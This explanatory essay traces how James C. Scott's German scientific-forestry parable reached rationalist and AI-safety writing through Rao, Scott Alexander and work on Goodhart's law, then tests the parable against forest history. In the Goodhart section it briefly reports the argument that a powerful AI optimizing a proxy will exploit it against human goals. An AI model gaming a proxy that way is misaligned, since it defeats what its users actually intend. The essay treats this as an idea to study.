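# How the scientific forestry parable entered AI safety and rationalist discourse

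## What is the forestry story, and who has retold it?

The forestry story is about how foresters in the German states, from the late eighteenth century onward, replaced mixed woodland with uniform stands of conifers, and how the trees fared afterward. The American political scientist James C. Scott told it in 1998 as a parable about how governments see the world. Bloggers retold it, and it reached people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom read it as a warning against pursuing a simple measure of success too hard.

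In brief, the story is that officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from the crown's forests, and timber was the part that brought in money. They counted the trees, calculated how much wood each would yield, and began to remake the forest to fit their calculations. They cleared the underbrush and replaced the mixture of oak, beech and linden with Norway spruce, all of one age, in straight rows. The first crop was superb. The second grew badly because the first had depended on soil that the old forest had built up and the plantations could not renew. Storms and insects did more damage among identical trees, and villagers lost their grazing, wild food and medicinal plants. The foresters' tables covered only wood, so they left out the soil, the risk from storms and insects, and the villagers' losses.

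### Scott and his vocabulary

Scott (1936–2024) taught at Yale and wrote for much of his career about peasants in Southeast Asia. He explained in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that he set out to learn why states have always seemed hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and hill farmers, but ended up writing about how states gain control over their subjects. The forestry story opens the first chapter and takes up about ten pages. Scott had been publishing versions of that chapter since November 1994. The book then covers surnames, land registers, planned cities, Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers. Scott explicitly used forestry as a metaphor for all of these.

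Writers who retold the story also adopted Scott's terms. Legibility is the arrangement of a place or a people so that a distant administrator can count, compare and control it. In 1849, for instance, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered Filipinos to take permanent surnames from an alphabetical catalog, so that officials could keep a complete list of taxpayers. Scott did not think legibility was bad in itself, because states need some of it for public health and poor relief.

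High modernism is Scott's name for an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society and nature on scientific lines, which he distinguishes from science itself. Brasília, Brazil's planned capital built on empty land, is a common example. Metis, a term from classical Greek, means practical, local knowledge that people gain by experience and find hard to write down as rules. Work-to-rule strikes show how much production depends on metis, because work nearly stops when workers follow the rulebook to the letter.

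Later writers have greatly broadened the meaning of legibility. In *Legibility as a relationship* (2020), MacIver uses illegibility to mean how much work someone must do to understand a system, and admits to using the concept "wrong" but prefers the new usage. Aceso Under Glass' *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) applies the term to books and articles whose claims a reader can easily check, which makes legibility plainly a virtue. Scott's sense is narrower and more political, because it involves somebody at the center who wants to tax, conscript or manage the people being counted.

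### The bloggers

People were discussing the book online well before the rationalist community took an interest. The economist Brad DeLong and the political scientist Henry Farrell argued about it on their blogs in 2007. The blog post *one-sided world* (21 December 2009) pairs the forestry parable with a passage from Marx on how understanding makes the world one-sided.

Later bloggers pointed back to Venkatesh Rao's essay *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility*, published on his blog Ribbonfarm on 26 July 2010. Rao is a writer and consultant with a doctorate in aerospace engineering, according to Courier's *My hit rate is good but not great*. Ribbonfarm's archive holds 1,133 posts by Rao and guests from 2007 to 2024. The essay gives the German forests one paragraph and reduces Scott's book to a seven-step recipe for failure. The planner looks at a complicated reality, fails to understand it,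 blames it for being irrational, and eventually imposes a tidy replacement that fails horribly.

Rao kept promoting the idea. At a small talk in Montreal, according to a Ribbonfarm post, Rao spent more time on Scott's book than on their own, *Tempo*. Ten years after Rao's essay, MacIver called legibility fairly foundational to their own thinking and recommended the essay to newcomers as an introduction. *The illogic of legibility* (2021), a post on a London School of Economics blog, quotes Rao's diagnosis just before its own version of the forestry story.

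Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. The blog was one of the main gathering places of the rationalist community, a loose circle of writers and readers around it, LessWrong and related sites, many of whom are concerned about the risks of AI. On 16 March 2017, Alexander published *Book Review: Seeing Like A State*, a review of James Scott's book that opens with two brisk, mocking paragraphs about the foresters. The story reached another audience when someone posted a link to the review, with extracts, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

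The story also reached people in start-ups. A July 2017 blog post with the same title as the book, *Seeing Like a State*, presented scientific forestry as an early case of over-optimizing a single metric, alongside clickbait headlines and the pageview.

### LessWrong and Goodhart's law

LessWrong describes itself as "a community blog devoted to refining the art of rationality." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded it in 2009. Many of its posts concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com*, a Russian copy of the site's feed, includes a post dated 2 October 2026 by an alignment team about software they built to speed up their own research. Some LessWrong posts also appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a more technical sister site.

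These sites have their own terms for measurement that goes wrong. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. When French officials in the eighteenth century taxed houses, they used the number of doors and windows as a proxy for the size of the house.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it more technically in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The French tax is an example. Peasants began to build with as few openings as they could, so the assessor could learn less about a house by counting them, and the damage to the peasants' health lasted more than a century. The case comes from Scott's book, and Alexander quotes it in the review,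 so a reader who knew Goodhart's law could easily have connected it with Scott.

LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, the site's reference entry, uses the example of a Soviet shoe factory rather than the forestry story. Officials graded the factory on the number of shoes it produced, so it made large quantities of tiny ones. The entry also applies the law to AI. If a powerful AI optimizes something that is usually a good proxy for what humans care about, the law predicts that the proxy will break down, because the AI optimizes the whole proxy, including the parts unrelated to the goal. The page also lists well over a hundred LessWrong posts on the subject, the latest from September 2026.

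David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant did much of the early sorting of these ideas. Manheim's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016) was a guest post on Ribbonfarm. Its main example is a school where administrators demand higher test scores. Teachers can raise the scores by teaching tricks for multiple-choice questions, without students learning more mathematics. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, then posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which separates four ways a proxy can fail. The post is on LessWrong and, according to a podcast reading of it, the AI Alignment Forum. The EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law lists it as further reading.

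The next spring, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) together wrote *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which defined the four types more exactly. The paper also explained that AI makes Goodhart effects matter more because it increases the power directed at optimizing the proxy.

In order of date, the main texts are these:

| Date | Text | Forestry in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Scott, *Seeing Like a State* | about ten pages |
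| 26 July 2010 | Rao, *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* | one paragraph |
| 9 June 2016 | Manheim, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* | none |
| 16 March 2017 | Alexander, *Book Review: Seeing Like A State* | two paragraphs |
| 30 December 2017 | Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy* | none |
| March 2018 | Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | none |
| 14 July 2026 (last edit) | LessWrong, entry on Goodhart's law | none |

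### Influence and resemblance

None of the texts devoted to Goodhart's law mentions a forest. This makes it harder to argue that Scott's story about foresters taught AI safety researchers to distrust proxies, and deciding what counts as influence therefore needs some care.

People keep discovering independently that measurement can backfire. Manheim and Garrabrant list several ideas closely related to Goodhart's law, including the Lucas critique in economics and Campbell's law, which says that social indicators corrupt the processes they are meant to monitor. So a passage about AI that sounds like Scott may not draw on his work. A link or citation to the earlier text, or a statement by the author about where the idea came from, would be better evidence of influence than resemblance alone.

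Aceso Under Glass explicitly uses the word "legible" "in the James C. Scott sense." A LessWrong post, *Legibility: Notes on "Man as a Rationalist Animal"*, quotes both Rao's recipe and Alexander's review, so both retellings reached that site.

Manheim's 2016 essay, published on Rao's blog, ties Goodhart's law to "imposed legibility" and offers an alternative to the "recipe for failure" in a linked piece. "Recipe for failure" matches a heading in Rao's own essay. Manheim therefore connected Goodhart's law to Rao's version of Scott eighteen months before Garrabrant's taxonomy, but he used only the concept of legibility and did not retell the forestry story.

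Garrabrant's taxonomy doesn't tell the forestry story or mention Scott. Its running example is basketball players and their height. His joint paper with Manheim doesn't tell the story either. Its seven references include Goodhart, Campbell, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a German book on perverse incentives, but not Scott or Rao. Manheim knew about legibility by then and may well have had it in mind, but nothing in the paper shows that he did.

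*The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, by a LessWrong user called blogospheroid, went up on 13 March 2010, four months before Rao's essay, so LessWrong users knew of Goodhart's law before Rao wrote, whatever they later took from him. The start-up post of July 2017 came out four months after Alexander's review, but that is little evidence that the review was its source, because its author could just as easily have read the book.

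This standard will miss some real influence, because bloggers repeat good stories years later without remembering where they read them, and so can't link to the source. A link also shows only that an author knew a text, not that it changed the author's mind.

Another reason to go back to the sources is that retellings drop details that matter to the argument. Scott called the new forests "a resounding success" in the short run. One rotation, the time from planting a stand of trees to felling it, might take eighty years. Rao moves directly from the planting to "catastrophes" that were "inevitable," and Alexander follows the planting with "This went poorly." Neither mentions the profits from the first crop, so a reader of the blogs could conclude that such schemes fail fast and that somebody would notice. Scott's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on a proxy, because the yields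 looked excellent for longer than a forester's career.

Scott's account was itself a retelling, drawn largely from a single essay by Henry Lowood on how foresters in the German states used quantitative methods. For the decline of the second generation of spruce, Scott quoted the forester Richard Plochmann secondhand, from another author's book. Mistakes could have entered at any of these steps, including the ones before Scott.

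## What did James C. Scott's own account say?

Scott titled the opening section of chapter 1 of *Seeing Like a State* "The State and Scientific Forestry: A Parable." He wrote that the history of forestry is important in its own right, but that he would use it as a metaphor for how powerful institutions with narrow interests come to know things and manipulate them. His two main examples of such institutions were state bureaucracies and large commercial firms. The account ends on page 22 of the 1998 edition and has thirty-one notes. Scott used several of them to qualify his claims in the text.

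### A single number

Scott starts with early modern rulers, who wanted income from their forests. He says, "exaggerating only slightly," that their officials therefore saw each forest as the money its timber could bring in every year. They had some other concerns, such as ship timber and fuel for the population. Scott adds in a note that kings also protected the habitat of the deer and boar they hunted.

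To show how much the revenue figure omitted, Scott lists what people took from trees besides salable wood. Leaves fed cattle and thatched roofs, bark went into medicines and tanning, and sap made resin. He quotes a long entry on the elm from John Evelyn's *Sylva*, a seventeenth-century English book on trees. Evelyn wrote that elm wood was good for waterworks, coffins and hatmakers' blocks, and that the crushed leaves healed cuts. The revenue figure also left out nearly all the other plants and animals, and the forest's importance as a place of worship or refuge.

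Scott finds the officials distinctive for how narrow their interest was, how far they elaborated it, and above all for their power to make the forest conform to it. He does not blame them for abstraction itself, which he says nearly all analysis needs, and he notes that the entry on forests in Diderot's *Encyclopédie* focused almost as heavily on revenue.

In another note, Scott concedes that "ignore" is too weak a word for how states treated the villagers' uses of the forest. The historian Ramachandra Guha had reminded him that states typically tried to control or extinguish any practice that interfered with their plans. If Guha is right, some of the villagers' losses were deliberate, and better measurement would not have prevented them.

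### Nails, cones and tables

Scott relied on Henry Lowood's essay "The Calculating Forester" for the next part of his account. The essay appeared in Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), a collection on the spread of measurement during the Enlightenment.

Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow, say eighty, and cut one plot a year. This worked only if equal areas held equal amounts of wood, and they rarely did, because the large, valuable trees grew unevenly and the maps were poor. By the late eighteenth century officials also feared that wood was running short. Lowood quotes a survey from around 1770 that described woods in the Palatinate, in western Germany, as so ruined that hardly a bird could fly from tree to tree.

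Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, counted trees by having his assistants walk side by side through the wood with boxes of colored nails, one color for each of five size classes. They judged the size of every tree, marked it with the matching nail, and counted their remaining nails at the end of the day. An assistant who started with 200 red nails and came back with 60 had marked 140 trees of that size. Beckmann knew from experience roughly how much wood a tree of each size yielded, so he could multiply the counts by those yields to estimate the total. In Scott's version, he did this on a sample plot, and the foresters scaled the result up to the whole forest and put a price on it.

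Later foresters used geometry. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, treated a tree as a cone, whose volume is a third of its base area times its height. Until then, foresters had commonly valued a tree in proportion to its diameter, which undervalues big trees, since a trunk twice as thick holds four times as much wood at the same height. To find out how much of a stack of firewood was air, Oettelt had a stack of about 110 cubic feet chopped into small pieces, measured each piece, and found that the gaps took up between 14 and 18 cubic feet.

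Foresters used this work to compile tables for a standardized tree, the *Normalbaum*. They could, for example, use the height and circumference of a sixty-year-old pine on good soil to look up how much wood it contained. With the tables and a few field tests, a chief forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of an entire forest while rarely leaving the office. Scott calls this a paradox because the forester could see the whole forest only by ignoring everything in it except commercial wood.

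Scott made some mistakes in condensing this history. He credits Beckmann with a sample plot, but Lowood's essay mentions none in describing Beckmann's method. It associates sampling with the mathematically trained foresters who came later and gave up counting tree by tree. Ten pages after describing the nails, Scott also refers to "Beckmann's Normalbaume," although Beckmann's assistants had marked real trees. These mistakes don't undermine the parable, but they make the change from counting trees to calculating with ideal ones look quicker than it was.

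### Planting the forest to match

So far the foresters had simplified only their records. Scott thought that achievement "impressive enough," but he called the next step decisive. The foresters began to plant forests that were easier to count, with fewer species, often just one, and large tracts planted in rows all at once. In a note, he loosely compared the result to Heisenberg's principle in physics, because officials who acted on what they chose to observe gradually changed the forest until it resembled their simplified picture.

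Scott lists "minimum diversity" among the watchwords of the new science. In Lowood, this is mostly a rule for calculation, under which foresters worked with standard trees and size classes instead of individual trees. It is easily mistaken for a rule for planting, but Lowood dates the uniform plantations to the nineteenth century, after the founders of the science had worked out their methods.

Managers had practical reasons to like the new forests. Unskilled crews could work in them by following a few written rules, and merchants got logs of about the same length and width. Foresters could also run experiments, varying the fertilizer or the weeding in stands where every tree had the same age and species. One product of this research was the "financial rotation," a calculation of the best year to fell a stand. The forester fells the trees when another year of growth would add less value than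 a new crop on the same ground, after allowing for the cost of felling and replanting.

Neatness then became a goal in itself. Scott writes that chief foresters inspected a forest much as an officer inspects troops, and that the guard of an untidy section could expect trouble. Workers kept the forest tidy by removing fallen trees and branches, which later turned out to matter for the soil. Scott leaves out a practical benefit of laying forests out geometrically. Heinrich Cotta, one of the founders of scientific forestry, turned an irregular patchwork of woodland into something like a chessboard, and Lowood explains that foresters could time the felling on such a grid so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind.

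### The first rotation

Scott says that scientific forestry worked. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, produced more usable wood, raised the return on forest land and appreciably shortened the time to harvest. Other countries copied the system, and by the end of the nineteenth century German forestry dominated the field. Gifford Pinchot, the second chief forester of the United States, studied at a French school with a German-style curriculum, and the British hired a German to manage the forests of India and Burma.

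He gives no figures or source for any of these gains. In a note to the passage, he writes that three rotations of a forest might take two hundred years, or the careers of six foresters, whereas three crops of maize take three years. He adds that for most forests standing at the time, the results of the third rotation were not yet known.

Scott's figure of eighty years for one rotation is at the short end of the range given by Richard Plochmann, a Munich forester. In Maunder and Mason's *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (1969), Plochmann gave about 80 to 120 years for German spruce and pine.

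Scott later blames the foresters' "relatively short time horizon," which is a little unfair. Their stated aim was the greatest constant volume of wood, which meant cutting no more in one year than the forest could supply again a century later. Georg Hartig, another of the founders, drew up a fold-out felling plan that extended into the twenty-first century. The foresters planned far ahead, but mainly for wood, and they assumed in their tables that a site would keep growing it as well as before.

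### The second rotation

The damage became obvious only after foresters had planted a second crop of conifers. Scott's evidence for this comes from the same Munich forester, Plochmann, who wrote in *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968) that the consequences took about a century to show clearly. Many pure stands had grown excellently in the first generation but showed "an amazing retrogression" in the second. Over two or three generations, pure spruce often fell by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use to rate a stand's growth. Plochmann put the lost production at 20 to 30 percent.

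Scott found the passage in *The Redesigned Forest* (1988) by Chris Maser, a critic of intensive forestry, and says he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, an authority on forestry at Yale. The parable's history of measurement came from a different source, Lowood, who spends about a sentence on the ecological damage.

The only figure Scott gives for the outcome is the 20 to 30 percent loss, which compares later spruce with earlier spruce. He never says how much more wood the first plantations produced than the mixed forests before them. If they produced 50 percent more, a later loss of 30 percent would still leave the second crop about 5 percent ahead of the old forest. The passage shows that the yields did not last, but not that the foresters ended up with less wood than they started with.

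The most detailed ecology in Scott's account is in a note giving Plochmann's explanation of the decline. Spruce has shallow roots, but the first generation grew where broadleaf trees had stood, and its roots could follow the deep channels the old roots had left. By the second generation the soil had compacted, so the roots stayed near the surface and reached fewer nutrients.

The first spruces also fed on the mild humus that the broadleaf trees had built up, but could not replace it. Spruce needles rot slowly and form a raw, acidic humus. Its acids washed nutrients out of the soil and killed much of the life in it, which slowed rotting further and produced more raw humus. Scott describes the first crop as "mining" soil capital that the old forest had accumulated.

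He adds several other causes. Clearing away dead trees and fallen logs deprived the soil of material and removed the homes of animals that helped build it. Insects and fungi that specialize in spruce could multiply when there was nothing but spruce, and foresters then had to pay for pesticides. A storm that flattens the old trees of one species will usually spare young trees and other species, but a uniform stand has few of either. Scott compares a mixed forest to a merchant who sends out many ships of different designs, and so is unlikely to lose them all.

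Of these causes, the soil best explains why the trouble came late. Storms threaten a uniform stand from its first generation, so they do not explain a slow decline in growth. Some of the evidence is only loosely related to nineteenth-century Germany. Scott takes his list of pests from Maser, along with an estimate that removing both standing dead trees and fallen logs eliminates 29 percent of wildlife species. That estimate is for intensively managed young forests in general. He also says that Germans adopted a new word, *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), for the worst cases, but cites no source.

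Plochmann accepted single-species planting in some cases. In the interview with Maunder and Mason, he recommended growing Douglas fir, a North American tree, in large pure stands. German foresters had cautiously planted it in small groups among other trees, where it outgrew its neighbors and storms knocked it down. He thought the mixture had been a mistake because Douglas fir forms pure stands after fires in its native range. But he advised mixing Japanese larch with beech to protect the soil. Scott's position also allows for exceptions. He calls monocultures more fragile "as a rule" and says in a note that pure stands occur in nature, usually under constrained conditions.

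### What Scott conceded

Scott's account includes several qualifications that retellings could easily lose. He says that planned and unplanned felling had already degraded many of the old forests, and that foresters first planted Norway spruce in the hope of restoring them. The profits from the first rotation were so large that hardly anyone tried to return to mixed woodland. In this version, the foresters' mistake is their reluctance to give up a profitable crop that began as a reasonable repair, rather than a failure to understand a healthy forest. Scott cites no source for this version, though he thanks Arvid Nelson, who was writing a thesis on East German forestry, for information on the history.

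Scott also says that the perfectly regular forest "was not and could not ever be realized in practice." Hills, fires, storms and disease got in the way. So did people living nearby, who went on grazing animals, stealing firewood and making charcoal because no state could police that much woodland. His references for this include a novel by Balzac, studies of England and the American South, and one German case, Karl Marx's early journalism on wood theft in the Rhineland.

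German foresters disagreed among themselves. In a note, Scott mentions Karl Gayer (he spells it "Geyer"), who argued for mixed forests and natural regeneration. Scott thinks foreign governments imported the other school's version because of its early profits, and that officials picked the parts of German forestry that suited them. In 1868 Dietrich Brandis, the German in charge of India's forests, proposed community forests alongside the state's production forests, but British administrators vetoed the community forests.

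Germans also pioneered efforts to repair the damage. They put up nesting boxes for the owls and woodpeckers that had lived in hollow trees. They reintroduced spiders and raised colonies of ants, whose nests local schoolchildren looked after. Scott got these details from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides, which praised the measures as an alternative to spraying. Scott is less impressed. He says the results were mixed and the foresters were trying to recreate the ecology of a diverse forest while still planting a single species.

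### The forest and the rest of the book

Scott draws a fairly limited lesson, which one can accept and still want to measure timber. He uses the parable to illustrate the danger of taking apart a complex and poorly understood set of relations "in order to isolate a single element of instrumental value." In chapter 8, on agriculture, he returns to forests and says that the plantations were profitable but considerably reduced the forest's long-term productivity. He suggests that the most important practical division may be between people who want high production soon and people who want it to last.

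In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott objects to planning that shuts out local knowledge. He says in the introduction that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning or even high modernism. The blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes the book as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific, and its conclusion as moderate, which fits what Scott wrote.

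He also tries to prevent a free-market reading. His criticism of a certain kind of state is "by no means a case" for the unregulated markets that the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman urged. Large-scale capitalism simplifies and standardizes just as much, he argues, except that for capitalists simplification has to be profitable. In the forestry section, he likewise finds the logic of the state's foresters virtually identical to that of commercial exploitation. He was tempted to add that states take a longer view of forests than companies, which had stripped the woods of the American Upper Midwest and then sold the land or let it go for unpaid taxes. He decided against it because states at war or short of money can be equally shortsighted.

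The parable is also only part of Scott's explanation for the great failures of the twentieth century. He argues that a full-fledged disaster needs four things together: an administrative order imposed on nature and society, a high-modernist faith in redesigning life on scientific lines, an authoritarian state willing to force the design through, and a civil society too weak to resist. He says administrative order alone is an ordinary tool of government. In chapter 3 he counts three elements instead, because he includes administrative ordering in high modernism, which he describes as the ambition already at work in forestry, "raised to a far more comprehensive and ambitious level."

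The forests are a clear example of administrative ordering but a poor example of high modernism, which Scott associates with the period from about 1830 to the First World War. Foresters devised the system before 1800 to provide the crown with revenue, although the planting continued into the high-modernist period and Scott does call the ideal forest a "utopian dream." In chapter 3, he himself uses scientific forestry as an example of the older kind of state, which pursued the ruler's wealth and power and had not yet taken on improving everyone's lives. He adds that such states lacked consistent coercive power. The villagers were also able to resist, and kept grazing their animals in the plantations.

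Trees are a special case because, as Scott notes when he turns to taxation, they are not political actors. He does call the plantations "a disaster for peasants," but he set out to explain much larger catastrophes, including Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward. He covers the ideology and coercion behind those in later chapters.

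## How well does Scott's account match the history of German forests?

Scott claimed only "metaphorical value" for his account, so a few wrong dates would not hurt it much. But later writers repeat the story as history, and parts of it are less certain than they sound. Foresters did cover much of Germany with conifers, but they have argued since the 1920s about whether the second crop generally failed. Scott was also mistaken about the word *Waldsterben*.

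### The old forest

Much of the woodland that the conifers replaced was in poor condition. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022), a study from the Technical University of Dresden, describes severe deforestation and degradation in Germany during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, caused by overcutting, grazing and the removal of litter. Villagers raked up this litter, the fallen leaves and needles, as bedding for their animals, which also removed the nutrients in it from the woods.

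Spiecker (2024), a forest scientist at Freiburg, writes that people began exploiting Central Europe's forests 1,500 years ago, and lists pasture, litter raking, mining and potash making among the causes of the damage.

Scott knew that many of the old woods were worn out, yet he credits the first spruce crop's success to soil that a "diverse old-growth forest" had long been enriching. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because generations of villagers raking litter from a wood would have left fewer nutrients for the spruce. The worn-out woods and the rich soils may have been in different places, but Scott doesn't say so. His account is simplified, and a retelling in which planners cut down a healthy ancient forest is wrong about much of Germany.

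The eighteenth-century wood shortage is harder to judge. Scott treats it as real and mentions government competitions for more efficient woodstoves as a sign of concern. The competitions show that officials were worried, but not how much wood there was. Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, writes that much of Europe faced a wood crisis by then and that forest covered only 14 percent of France in 1789. Powers, who worked for the United States Forest Service, gives the history that foresters have usually told.

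Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, are more suspicious of the claim that overexploitation made scientific forestry necessary, which they call a "trope" of older forest history. They explain that forest history began in the nineteenth century as a branch of scientific forestry and gave the profession a tradition and a popular argument in its favor. They don't deny that people overused the forests, but if foresters wrote the history, one has to ask who was short of wood and what they needed it for.

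Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a mining official, wrote a 1713 treatise urging landowners to replant what they cut. He was alarmed by a wood shortage that mines and smelters had caused, according to a *Science* article by Gabriel Popkin excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany*. The officials Scott describes feared for the crown's revenue, and also that peasants without firewood would start poaching wood. A forest with no large timber left could be useless to a smelter or a treasury and still feed a village's cattle. The evidence that forests were degraded is good, but historians dispute that there was a general wood famine that only scientific forestry could end.

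### The spread of the conifers

Scott dates the methods to between about 1765 and 1800 and the planting to "much of the nineteenth century." Both dates are reasonable, but people had already been sowing conifers for centuries, and spruce kept spreading long after 1900. In 1368 the city of Nuremberg sowed several hundred hectares of burned land with pine, spruce and fir, which Powers lists as the first record of artificial reforestation in Europe. Spiecker dates the start of Central Europe's forest restoration to the sixteenth century, when it came partly from planting trees on abandoned farmland, where there was no old forest to replace.

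The public forests of Baden-Württemberg, in the southwest, show how gradual the change was. According to Spiecker (2017), Norway spruce made up about 20 percent of these forests in 1850, 31 percent in 1900 and 40 percent from 1975 to 1985, while beech fell from about 40 percent to just over 20 percent. Nearly half of the increase in spruce came after 1900.

Some of that later planting had little to do with eighteenth-century tables. After the Second World War, Popkin writes, the Allies demanded timber as reparations, and foresters planted spruce and pine monocultures where beech and oak would have grown naturally. Seventy-year-old spruce stands that are dying today were probably planted in this period.

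None of these figures measures monoculture directly, because a species' share of the forest doesn't show how much of that species grows in pure stands. But they do fit the general shift Scott describes, from broadleaf trees to softwoods. In a 1969 interview with Maunder and Mason, Plochmann said softwoods, meaning spruce and pine, made up 70 percent of West Germany's main species. Scott says about three-quarters of the trees had once been broadleaf.

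The reasons for the change are less favorable to Scott's argument. According to the Dresden study, beech declined so much in the nineteenth century because foresters switched from felling selected trees to clear-cutting, and conifers were easier to establish on the open ground. Young beech suffered from frost, compacted soil and browsing deer. Conifers were also more profitable, at a time when industry needed a great deal of wood.

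A forester could have planted spruce for any of these reasons without caring whether the forest was easy to count. The explanations overlap, since Scott mentions the profits and the convenience, and clear-cutting produces the even-aged stands that the yield tables described. But the tables may have mattered less than he suggests, because foresters had other good reasons to plant conifers, including the poor state of the land.

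It is also misleading to speak of one German plan, because there was no German nation state until 1871, and Hölzl and Oosthoek point out that central authorities ran the forests only under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. Scott avoids this mistake by naming Prussia and Saxony, but his claim that the science was German in origin is less well supported. *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers?* ("The 'German forest' as a product of transnational knowledge transfer?") notes that the forestry works of the French writer Duhamel du Monceau appeared in German between 1762 and 1766, just as Scott's story begins.

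The history therefore supports the claim that conifers spread, but any version in which a government invents a method and promptly replants the country with it is simplified.

### The second crop

The decline in growth is the most important part of Scott's story, but it has the weakest evidence. Scott took it from Plochmann's 52-page booklet of 1968 on West German forestry as a whole. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann names no plots and gives no measurements, and he describes the decline as a well-known fact that foresters had often observed. His estimate of a 20 to 30 percent loss is thus an expert's summary of professional experience, which readers can't check against data.

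Part of that experience came from Saxony. In 1923 a forester named Wiedemann reported that large areas of second- and third-rotation spruce in the middle and lower elevations of the state forests were growing poorly and looked sick, according to *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* by Evans, a British plantation specialist. Researchers variously blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive forestry in general. Evans concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on sites that did not suit it.

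According to Powers, this could happen where conifers replaced hardwoods on badly drained lowland clay. The old root channels gradually became plugged, so water stood in the soil in the wet season and kept the spruce roots near the surface, where they dried out in a drought.

Plochmann also thought that the second generation's roots stayed shallow, but he stressed a failing supply of nutrients rather than waterlogging and drought. The two foresters also disagree about how common the decline was. Powers writes that on better-drained land, "spruce sickness" either did not occur or occurred only where earlier use had already damaged the soil. He also cites a 1975 review of European research by Stone, who concluded that the declines were often "more mythical than real." Stone found that where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation had generally grown better than the first.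 He traced the real declines to farming between crops, litter gathering, and soil differences that predated the plantations.

Powers's paper defends planted forests and concentrates on the Pacific Northwest, where Americans were arguing about logging. He traces part of the opposition to "historical misconceptions" about conifers and soil, and cites Chris Maser, whose book was the source of Scott's quotation from Plochmann. Powers says no objective research supports Maser's claim that large dead logs are essential stores of fungal spores. Scott therefore took his German evidence from one side of an American dispute, probably without meaning to.

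Good evidence supports at least part of what Plochmann said about soil. In the 1920s some foresters in Saxony's Ore Mountains planted beech in circles 10 to 25 meters across, spaced 40 to 50 meters apart among the spruce. They hoped that the beech leaves would restore the soil and that the trees would seed a mixed forest.

The Dresden researchers went back nearly a century later and examined the humus along four 100-meter lines, each through the middle of a beech group. The humus was thinnest and most biologically active among the beeches, and the benefit extended about 40 meters from the center. Under the spruce farther away, more of the humus was thick and slow to rot. On two other plots, they found young beech as far as 69 meters from the nearest parent tree.

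These results confirm that spruce litter makes poorer humus than beech litter and that foresters in the 1920s were right about the remedy. But the researchers did not measure whether spruce grew more slowly on the poorer humus.

Settling the question would require comparing successive crops on the same ground, which foresters have rarely been able to do. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a chapter published by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that few people keep records from one rotation to the next, measurement methods change, and the exact position of old plots gets lost. Studies also tend to begin where somebody has noticed a problem, which makes decline look more common than it is.

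The chapter says later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. Its writer also ran the long-term plots in Swaziland that Evans describes, so the chapter is almost certainly by Evans too and not an independent source.

Permanent plots in southwestern Sweden allow a direct comparison of successive generations of Norway spruce. The plots lie within about 100 hectares of very uniform land that has carried forest for hundreds of years. In its first forty years, the second generation yielded about 40 percent more wood than the first had. However, most of the first generation's growth came between 1880 and 1919, and most of the second's came after 1950, when air pollution was adding nitrogen to the soil. The added nitrogen may have made the second generation grow faster, even if the soil was otherwise no better.

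Evidence from other species suggests that a plantation can decline badly, but that planting a single species is not enough to cause it. In South Australia, the second crop of Monterey pine grew about 30 percent less than the first. Researchers eventually blamed weeds and the burning of branches and other debris after felling, which destroyed organic matter. When foresters changed their practices and used better planting stock, the second and third crops outgrew the first.

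Chinese fir did worse. Chinese researchers reported that its yield fell by about 10 percent in the second rotation and by up to another 40 percent in the third. Workers in China commonly took whole trees, including the foliage and sometimes the roots, and burned what was left.

In Swaziland, by contrast, Evans followed three rotations of a Mexican pine that a company grew as a monoculture, without thinning or fertilizer, and felled every 15 to 17 years. He at first suspected a general decline, but a later comparison of more than 100 matched plots found few significant drops between the first crop and the second. There was a real decline on about 13 percent of the land, where the soil is poor in phosphate. On the granite soils under most of the forest, the third crop held 11 percent more wood than the second.

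Three of the Swazi rotations take about fifty years, so foresters can learn from a mistake much faster with these trees than with spruce. Even so, the cases point to the same cause, since yields fell where people removed or burned the organic matter or where the soil was already deficient. This supports Scott's remark about tidy foresters hauling away the dead wood more than it supports his emphasis on growing one species. Villagers raking litter could therefore also have done some of the damage.

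German forests as a whole now grow faster than they used to. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) found that spruce and beech stands in Central Europe's oldest experimental forest plots were adding volume 10 to 30 percent faster than in 1960. They compared calendar years, not rotations, so their finding does not directly contradict Plochmann.

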